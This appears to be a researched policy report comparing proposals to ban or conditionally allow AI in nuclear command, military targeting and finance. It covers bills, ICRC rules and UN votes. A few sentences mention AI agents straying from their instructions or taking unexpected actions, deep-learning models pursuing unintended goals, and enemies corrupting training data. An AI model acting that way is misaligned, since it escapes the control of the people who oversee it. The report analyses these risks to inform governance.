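# Restricting AI in nuclear command, military decisions and finance

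## Where AI is used in nuclear command, military decisions and finance

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises patterns, makes forecasts, or produces text and plans, usually after learning from large amounts of data. Governments, armed forces and financial firms are adding it to systems where one error can kill many people or spread losses through markets within minutes. In nuclear command, it could help a state judge whether an attack is under way. In conventional war, it already helps staff sort intelligence and identify targets. Banks and investment firms use it to score loans and look for fraud, and a few asset managers give it some authority over trades.

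Governments and scholars disagree about how far to restrict these uses, and most hold some version of one of three views. Supporters of prohibition would forbid certain uses no matter how well a system performs in tests. Supporters of conditional use would allow AI where a person keeps authority and the system has proved reliable in tests. Supporters of rapid adoption think delay is more dangerous than early use. Much of the machinery they are debating has run automatically for decades.

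### From warning to launch order

A state's nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. Most public information about NC3 concerns the United States. The American system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the system through an imagined first strike, from the first heat signature to the launch crews.

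Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars on the ground then track its flight. Computers have done much of this work since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network began to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft. Later radars filtered cluttered signals automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were matching infrared signatures to tell a missile plume from its background. Today's warning software still largely follows fixed rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. These rules always give the same output for the same input, and human operators then check the result. A newer tool called Pathfinder works for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. It merges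 data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture.

Officers then have to assess whether the signals mean a real attack. American practice calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, to register the same event. The Pentagon reinforced this safeguard after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The warning data starts a series of conferences over secure links, which the president and senior commanders join as the evidence gets stronger. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for an attack by submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles.

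Many of the proposals for AI concern these first two stages. Better software might distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories against cluttered backgrounds. The hope is that clearer data would reach commanders sooner and give them more time to talk. Hays also reports the concern that automated aids at these stages could make a miscalculation more likely.

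Most planning happens long before a crisis. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, keeps a library of prepared strike options and can adapt them as events unfold. The proposal here is for software that would run something like a war game in near real time, using databases and intelligence reports to estimate how an adversary might react to each American move. It might also identify options that planners had missed.

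Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with the plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card before choosing an option. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions. It also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use, which means a system cannot take those actions until a person approves. Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications, and reports that most analysts would limit it to supporting roles.

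A command centre in the Pentagon turns the president's choice into a short encrypted message and sends it simultaneously by radio, satellite, and very low frequency signals from aircraft, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and most American weapons have electronic locks that open only to an authorised command. AI could reroute traffic around jamming or a cyberattack faster than operators can, or spot irregularities when crews authenticate an order. But the designers of the locks meant them to slow the process and give people a last chance to intervene, and Hays points out that software tuned for speed may work against that purpose.

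### Intelligence, targets and plans

The Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote a 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat". Some AI work on nuclear systems continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Scharre and Depp describe Iran as the most notable recent case in which the Pentagon used AI to support analysis and planning.

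Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which gather, rank or summarise information or propose options, while a person formally decides. In intelligence analysis, the best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect objects in surveillance data. Detection is followed by target nomination, in which someone proposes a particular person, vehicle or building for attack, and the Pentagon expected Maven to make this step more efficient. Israel's Gospel system processes battlefield data and produces tactical recommendations. Ukraine has used AI in drone operations. Mishra and Reiner expect that, within the next few years, planning software will be able to generate and compare several courses of action in seconds.

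The Pentagon's programme for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to link sensors, weapons and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, with AI sorting the data that passes between them. The programme is for conventional war, but Hays considers its core tools, such as automated threat detection, directly relevant to nuclear forces. Conventional and nuclear forces already share some hardware. The satellites that the United States has certified to carry nuclear orders carry conventional traffic most of the time. A government that wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command would therefore have to decide what to do about shared equipment and about outside data that enters the nuclear system.

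### Banks and markets

Financial firms have used some forms of AI for a decade or more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how algorithmic trading firms, whose programs buy and sell by set rules, use machine learning to improve the forecasts behind their strategies. Investment managers use newer text-generating models to search sources such as social media posts for relationships that might suggest a trade. Some banks use AI to screen and score loan applicants, price loans and set money aside for losses, although the Bank judged in April 2025 that AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall. Insurers were further along, widely using AI to set prices and decide whom to cover.

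Payments are changing more slowly. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that a person still made the payment (Breeden, 2026). Technology and payment companies are working to automate the payment too.

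Financial firms' most common uses of AI are internal. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 79% of financial firms had at least begun a trial of AI for process automation, 75% for software engineering, 74% for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling.

Estimates of how many financial firms use AI agents vary with the question asked. The Cambridge researchers found that 52% of the financial firms they surveyed use them. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech on 1 October 2026 that only 5% of asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), from Portugal's ECO.

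Both figures can be right. The Cambridge figure counts firms using agents for any task and at any stage, and 29 of its 52 points are firms still running pilots. Its sample also has more fintechs (financial firms built around new technology) than traditional institutions, 203 to 149, and fintechs report more use of agents, 57% against 45%. Lagarde's figure covers only one kind of firm and one kind of power. An asset manager whose agents sort customer emails would raise the Cambridge total but not hers. Other evidence fits this reading. According to Breeden's evidence, trading firms mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk work such as research. The Brussels Times reports Lagarde as saying that most current uses in finance involve limited autonomy, even though nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. Neither survey figure measures how much money agents control, so a small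 share of firms could still matter if those firms were large. Lagarde also expects that the 5% may grow.

### How much people hand over

Armies and banks that use AI vary in how much they delegate to it. They delegate least when the software only summarises, as Pathfinder does with sensor data, Maven does with surveillance footage, and a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) does when it searches a bank's internal documents. A system that recommends options has more influence, because it determines which ones a person sees first. Gospel does this for officers and a shopping agent does it for a customer. The proposed tools for predicting an adversary's response would do it for a president.

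Past that point, the software itself acts. A firm can require human approval for every step, or only for the most important ones. Reuters (2026) reported in June that draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulators, would require human approval for high-risk actions by agents, such as transactions above a certain size. Breeden doubts that anyone could approve everything an agent does.

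In a looser arrangement, known as a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's OFFSET research programme explored something close to this with large swarms of autonomous machines under human supervision. Trading programs work similarly when staff set the limits and watch the results. So would a nuclear communications network that rerouted its own messages while operators watched. In the loosest arrangement, the system acts alone, and Hays puts a nuclear strike without human authorisation or veto in his highest class of risk.

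He also puts some decision support in that class, where people under time pressure treat a recommendation as authoritative. The labels are based on who has the formal power to approve or stop an action, not on how long that person had to think or what other evidence they had. A president with ten minutes and one favoured option on a screen is still formally in the loop. Finding out whether such approval catches errors requires experiments and accident records.

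### Why the three fields belong together

Mistakes in missile warning and share trading are dangerous for several of the same reasons. Losses are hard to undo. Nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch, as they could a bomber, and an air strike on the wrong building is just as final for the people inside. Time is also short. The president has only minutes to respond to a missile warning, and in finance the Financial Stability Board warns that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", before staff notice that an agent has strayed from its instructions.

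An AI system that performs well on ordinary data may also fail against an opponent who has studied how it works. A military enemy can jam a system's sensors, imitate a signal or corrupt its training data, and has the most reason to do so when the system matters most. Banks face the same problem from fraudsters, market manipulators and hackers.

Real examples of the worst events are also scarce. No state has had to assess a large nuclear attack, so developers must train and test warning software on simulations, exercises and false alarms. Financial markets generate vast amounts of data on normal days, but severe crises are rare and each has differed from the last. High accuracy in routine conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a nuclear attack or a severe financial crisis.

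The last shared condition is tight coupling, which means that the links between parts of a system are so fast and direct that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A false warning in a data network shared by several allies can reach all of them at once. In markets, the Bank of England worries that firms with similar AI models will build up similar positions and sell at the same moment under stress, so that each firm's sensible precaution lowers prices for the others. Simpler automated selling contributed to the brief crash in US share prices in May 2010.

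Designers can deliberately loosen such links. During the Cold War, the United States kept the command that assessed warnings separate from the one that would carry out a strike, partly to prevent an automatic or accidental launch. Much of AI's appeal is that it can connect systems that used to be separate, as Pathfinder does with its sensors. This gives commanders a fuller picture, but it may also let a fault in one system spread more easily to others.

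Errors in finance are easier to recover from than errors in nuclear command or military decisions. Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades, and central banks can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash. Breeden mentions deposit insurance, which lets customers reach their money after a bank fails, and debt that regulators can convert to absorb losses so that the largest firms keep running. Smaller failures also happen often enough for regulators to learn from them and change the rules. These measures protect the financial system better than they protect everyone who depends on it. The Bank of England warns that disorder in markets can make credit more expensive or cut it off, and cancelling a trade later does not reopen a company that closed because it could not get a loan.

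## The case for prohibiting some nuclear and military uses

Most supporters of prohibition do not oppose military AI in general. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, sponsors one of the bans now before the US Congress, yet her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), urges the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale". It also calls on armed forces to settle which decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The proposals differ mainly in how many decisions they reserve for people.

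### From the launch order back to the warning

The narrowest ban covers only the launch of a nuclear weapon. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the annual defence act. It covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final act when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers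 Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

These bans would allow almost every use of AI before the president's decision. Software could still classify a radar track as a missile, choose the targets in a strike plan and recommend an option to the president. A ban on AI "decisions" would probably also allow software to route or authenticate an order the president had already given, but a ban on AI in the "execution" of a launch might not.

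Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the Senate in June. It would forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons or, at an earlier stage, to select their targets. Software that only estimates how an adversary might react would remain legal. The Senate committee left her targeting ban out of the defence act. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, also wants to keep AI out of targeting. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) asked nuclear-armed states not to use AI to choose targets for war plans. He also opposes its use in "adaptive" targeting, in which an algorithm offers leaders new targets during a nuclear conflict.

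Her bill is also inconsistent about nuclear target selection and launch. One section forbids using AI for either, but another lists both among "high-consequence" applications, which the Pentagon may deploy if an official of at least under-secretary rank approves. A critic named González told the online magazine Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to call the bill a prohibition, because an under-secretary could approve targeting support or nuclear command and control. That is true of most of the listed uses. For target selection and launch, the ban would probably prevail, though the text is open to dispute.

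A ban on AI in warning and assessment would cover the earliest stage of the decision process, and none of these sponsors asks for one. Kimball would permit algorithms in early warning if they stayed physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no software fault could turn an alarm into a launch order. Alice Saltini, a specialist on AI and nuclear weapons at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, comes closer to excluding one class of software. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) judged current deep learning models, which use layers of artificial neurons trained to find patterns in data, unfit for high-stakes nuclear uses. She still saw benefits in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight.

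### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons are the main candidate for prohibition in conventional war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has sought binding rules on them since 2021. The ICRC (2026) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit.

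The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and all those that target people. It explains the ban on targeting people in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks on these weapons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Police forces might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire the weapons too.

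Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status this way.

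Much would remain legal under this ban. Warships could keep their automatic missile defences, which the ICRC lists among the autonomous weapons already in use. The ban would not cover decision-support systems such as Project Maven and Gospel, because a person still orders the strike. For those systems, the ICRC asks states more generally to preserve human control and judgement.

Gillibrand's bill is stricter on offensive weapons than the ICRC's rules. It would stop the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The most important exception covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, and these could fire only at objects. Homing missiles would stay legal if an operator had chosen the target. A weapon that searched for enemy tanks on its own could be legal under the ICRC's rules, but under Gillibrand's bill Congress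 would first have to approve it by name.

Simmons-Edler and other AI researchers also recommended in 2024 that governments ban the use of autonomous weapons without human control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want their field to help lead research on arms control.

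Slotkin would ban AI in nuclear launches and allow no waiver. She would also bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the defence secretary could waive this rule in extraordinary circumstances, for up to a year at a time, if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

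Slotkin's bill treats the two cases differently because nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear launch. The ICRC's *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026) describes the consequences of any nuclear detonation, including an accidental one, as "too catastrophic for such a risk ever to be acceptable". Taken literally, that is an argument against having nuclear weapons at all. States that keep them already accept some risk of accident, so the narrower question is whether they should accept more risk to use AI.

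In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and her colleague Yanliang Pan think that a numerical limit on risk could work better than a categorical ban. They base this idea on nuclear power regulation. By 1986, American regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million per year.

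Engineers would begin by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a model falsely detecting a missile. For each event, they would estimate the chance that backup systems fail to correct the data, then the chance that operators fail to check it, and so on until a mistaken strike. Multiplying these chances by the frequency of the first event gives the risk from that sequence. If the total risk from all sequences exceeded the ceiling, the state would have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

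But such a calculation is only as good as its estimates. Suppose engineers put the risk at 1 in 10 million per year, but there is a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the system and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

In most industries, engineers reduce this kind of doubt by studying failures. They cannot do that with nuclear war, or rehearse one realistically. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, stresses how much a test would have to include. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional networks feed into them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) concludes that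 no current model or simulation can capture all of this in a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

Years of good performance in peacetime would not show that a system would be reliable in a crisis either. Shanahan expects adversaries in a crisis to fabricate recordings of political and military leaders and to spread disinformation to distort the signs that analysts watch for. Saltini and Pan accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable.

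Some supporters would keep the bans even if engineers solved all these problems, because machines would still be unaccountable. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, quotes her as saying that people must make the most critical decisions, "not unaccountable machines". She has also called for an investigation into a suspected American strike on an Iranian girls' school in February 2026, which killed more than 100 children, and wants to know whether AI helped select the target. But a ban may not secure much accountability if the person who answers for a strike only approved a machine's recommendation.

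### Time to think

The Pentagon values AI partly for its speed, but in a nuclear crisis delay can be useful. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in February 2026. Its summary of their discussion, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), reports one panellist's argument that a slow response can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the joint chiefs of staff pressed President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles, but he chose a blockade and private negotiations, as The New Republic recounts in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.

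Faster systems on one side can also leave the other with less time to decide. Countries rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. Shanahan warns that if a rival could use AI to track these weapons continuously, their owner might be tempted to fire first for fear of losing them. Testing would not remove this danger, since a more accurate tracking system would be more threatening.

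A false belief about a rival's system could do similar damage. The Federation's earlier workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), describes the worry that states will assume the worst and believe an adversary has connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

The New Republic is also concerned about AI that forecasts attacks, because a forecast could prompt a pre-emptive strike on missiles still on the ground. It reports that a system from the American company Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, about 25,000 of them correct. A success rate of 78% sounds far too low to base a strike on, although the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the system was predicting. The bans on AI in nuclear launch and targeting would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to track an adversary's forces or forecast its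 attacks.

### What leaders believe before they decide

Shanahan supports keeping launch decisions in human hands, but he thinks a ban on automated launch deals with the easier problem, because governments understand that danger and can forbid it fairly easily. He worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe before they decide.

AI could contribute to a mistaken nuclear strike without being part of the nuclear system. Suppose an image-recognition program wrongly labels a convoy of trucks as missile launchers. An analyst uses a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary leaves out how uncertain that label was. A second team treats the summary as confirmation of its own suspicions. The president then hears that several sources point to an imminent attack, and personally orders a strike. The state has obeyed a ban on AI launch decisions, and the president may never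 learn that AI played a part.

Shanahan sees several ways for such errors to enter. Faults can spread and grow as connected systems pass data to one another. AI in conventional sensors and intelligence networks can affect nuclear decisions indirectly, and he considers its spread into those networks almost certain. Language models can influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners with no label showing that a model was involved. AI agents may add to the danger by taking unexpected actions. In each case, people are less likely to catch the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

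Some of this argument may soon be outdated. In September 2025, Shanahan judged language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions, and the models have improved a great deal since. But hidden influence is a problem even with good models. A leader who does not know that three reports rest on the same model's analysis of the evidence may count them as three independent confirmations. The use of AI near nuclear decisions is also growing. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission.

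Shanahan wants governments to study where AI affects nuclear decisions, and to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He would consider prohibitions where those studies found the combined effects too dangerous, but he does not want to halt the adoption of AI.

His argument complicates the case for a simple ban. Gillibrand's targeting rule would block one way AI can influence a president, but blocking all of them would mean removing AI from most military intelligence, which none of the sponsors proposes. The House Armed Services Committee has instead chosen controls that would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI for mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

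### Is "AI" too vague to ban?

One objection to these bans is that their exact scope is unclear. The Federation's 2025 workshop defined AI to include any computer system that does tasks traditionally requiring human intelligence. That includes the rule-based programs already used in American early warning. Gillibrand and Slotkin both take their definition from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Saltini notes that rule-based programs helped with missile targeting during the Cold War. Gillibrand's bill, read broadly, might therefore forbid planning software that the armed forces have used for decades.

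Saltini distinguishes firmly between rule-based programs, simple machine learning and deep learning, which suggests one reply. A government could keep its old rule-based programs and exclude deep learning from certain tasks. Deep-learning models can give wrong answers with high confidence, and engineers cannot fully trace how they reach them. The models also give hackers new ways in and may pursue goals that their users did not intend. But this distinction will need regular revision as the technology changes, and Saltini and Pan warn that excluding particular types of AI could create a false sense of security.

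Banning a function is more promising than banning a technology. The ICRC's proposed treaty language, which does not mention AI, would forbid autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, whether they use a neural network or a simple heat sensor. Kimball's demand for a physical gap between warning software and launch authority works the same way, because an inspector with access could look for a connection without deciding whether the software counted as AI.

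Some functions are still hard to define. Gillibrand's bill does not explain what it means to "select" a nuclear target. For conventional weapons, it treats the operator as selecting the target even when software finds and points out possible targets. If the same reading applied to nuclear planning, a program could legally propose a list of targets as long as an officer made the final choice.

### Tools that prevent mistakes

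The other main objection is that a ban could keep out software that makes nuclear war less likely. Participants in the 2026 meeting noted that AI could also reduce risk in many of the areas where it creates risk. The Federation recommends prioritizing uses such as maintenance, checking compliance with arms agreements and finding weaknesses in computer networks. Rhombus officials claim that their system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it might have seemed.

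Most of these tools would still be allowed under the proposed bans. Gillibrand's bill specifically protects the use of AI to defend weapons and military networks against cyberattack, and Kimball would allow it in early warning. Governments can also give leaders more time in ways that don't involve AI. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, and the Federation's 2025 report recommends comparing every AI proposal with alternatives such as a change of doctrine or a simpler technical upgrade.

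The objection has more force against a ban on AI in warning systems. A mistaken launch is just as irreversible when a tired officer or an old computer causes it. If AI would prevent more false alarms than it created, banning it would make a mistaken launch more likely. Irreversibility is a strong argument against letting software decide whether to launch, because a mistake could lead directly to a nuclear strike and the main gain is a few minutes. In warning, where people can still check the output against other sensors, the case for a ban depends on whether AI makes false alarms more or less common and whether people would catch the ones it caused.

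## The case for allowing AI under human control, and the rules built on it

Most governments would let AI sort information, recommend options and, in some weapons, choose targets, provided that people keep authority over it and answer for the results. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often take the same view of the weapons they would not ban. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

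### Better information, with a person responsible

Governments hope that AI will give commanders more information while leaving decisions to them. In nuclear warning, they hope for earlier detection and more time to decide, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

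Conditional use also keeps someone responsible. The law of war (international humanitarian law) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A court can try an officer who ignores these duties, but not a program. If an officer still makes the decision, the usual system of orders, inquiries and trials can keep working. This partly answers Senator Gillibrand's objection to "unaccountable machines".

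Some governments think autonomy in the weapon itself could spare civilians. In a November 2026 working paper, the United States argued that the right autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. For example, a guided missile that could recognise a school bus might abandon an attack, which an artillery shell could not do. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a digest of press reports in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, found no test data behind the claim in the coverage it reviewed.

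A government that accepts this case still has to define "human control". It could mean that a person approves each attack (a human in the loop), that a person supervises the weapon and can intervene (a human on the loop), or only that a commander sets limits on time and place before releasing the weapon. These arrangements differ greatly in what people and machines must do, but most existing rules require human control or judgement without specifying which one they mean.

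### American nuclear policy

The main American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the steps between the president's order and the launch to the stages before the order, including warning, assessment and advice, which worry Shanahan most.

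An engineer can't tell from either word exactly where a person has to be. For example, the review left open whether filtering is a critical action when a program discards most sensor readings as noise before any analyst sees them. If it is, a person must approve it, which would defeat much of the program's purpose. If it is not, software can determine which readings the analysts never see.

A posture review is policy rather than law, and a later administration can replace it. The Trump administration has kept the pledge in slightly different words. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kimball, the United States promised that a human would always stay in the loop, both in informing the president's nuclear decisions and in executing them. This version omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". Read strictly, the 2022 wording requires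 a person at every critical step, while one officer at each stage might satisfy the 2026 wording. The change may only be an abbreviation, since Strategic Command gave Congress the longer version in 2025.

Congress put part of the commitment into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as entering a code, so a system that launched unless somebody objected would violate the principle.

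The act is harder to undo than a posture review, because a president cannot repeal it alone. But the principle concerns how the armed forces carry out a president's decision, and it does not require a person to check the warning or advice behind that decision. It is also a statement of policy that lists no forbidden systems and sets no penalty for breaking it.

### Pledges by other nuclear states

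When Presidents Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The commitment appears in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty, and it does not define control. It also does not cover the warning that leads to the decision or the software that carries it out.

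Britain and France promised more in 2022, when they joined the United States in a paper pledging human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. Russia told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. AI could do much of the advising of those leaders without contradicting that statement.

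India supported a narrower principle at the United Nations in October 2026. Its delegate Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, said humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan, like Britain, France and the United States, endorsed the voluntary Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on responsible military AI. The blueprint refers to "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decision-making.

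Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of human control, though none has accepted a binding international rule. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public pledge. The agreement among the seven is weakened by what Su and colleagues find, which is that each country understands human control differently, perhaps as a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. The difference matters for a nuclear launch because a system with a human on the loop could launch by itself if the person watching hesitated.

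The pledges also don't specify how much time the person must have. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think such short warning times could push Pakistan to adopt more AI to respond faster.

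Governments could reduce this uncertainty by telling one another which tasks they leave to software and where a person must act. Kimball finds that the major nuclear states have not held sustained talks of this kind. He wants nuclear-armed states to give an international group of experts regular reports on the AI tools and safeguards in their nuclear command systems.

### The General Assembly's resolution

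On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to set a common standard by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI in those systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

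The Assembly's demand is broader than any of the national pledges in one respect, because it covers entire command systems, including their warning sensors and communications, whether or not they contain AI. A state could not escape it by arguing that a program with fixed rules is not AI. But the Assembly set no deadline and did not define control or oversight. Its resolution is also not legally binding, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis for a Singapore research institute.

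The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

France and Britain opposed a resolution that takes note of their own promise to keep humans in control. Together with the United States, they objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. That describes the text fairly, since the Assembly mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in warning or communications. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, while Pakistan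 complained that the resolution ignored AI risks outside command systems.

Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states also wanted to prevent even a voluntary resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible, because governments often cite such resolutions when they negotiate later rules, and it is compatible with the official reasons.

The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session, but no vote on a second resolution had been reported by early December. Separately, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

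### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The law of war already governs every attack, including attacks by autonomous weapons. An army that fires a weapon unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks the law whether or not the weapon uses AI. But the law does not specify how much a person must know or do before each strike, and governments have filled this gap mainly with their own policies.

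The most developed American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander might exercise judgement by deciding where to release a weapon, how long it may search and what kinds of targets it may attack, and the weapon could then select a particular target by itself.

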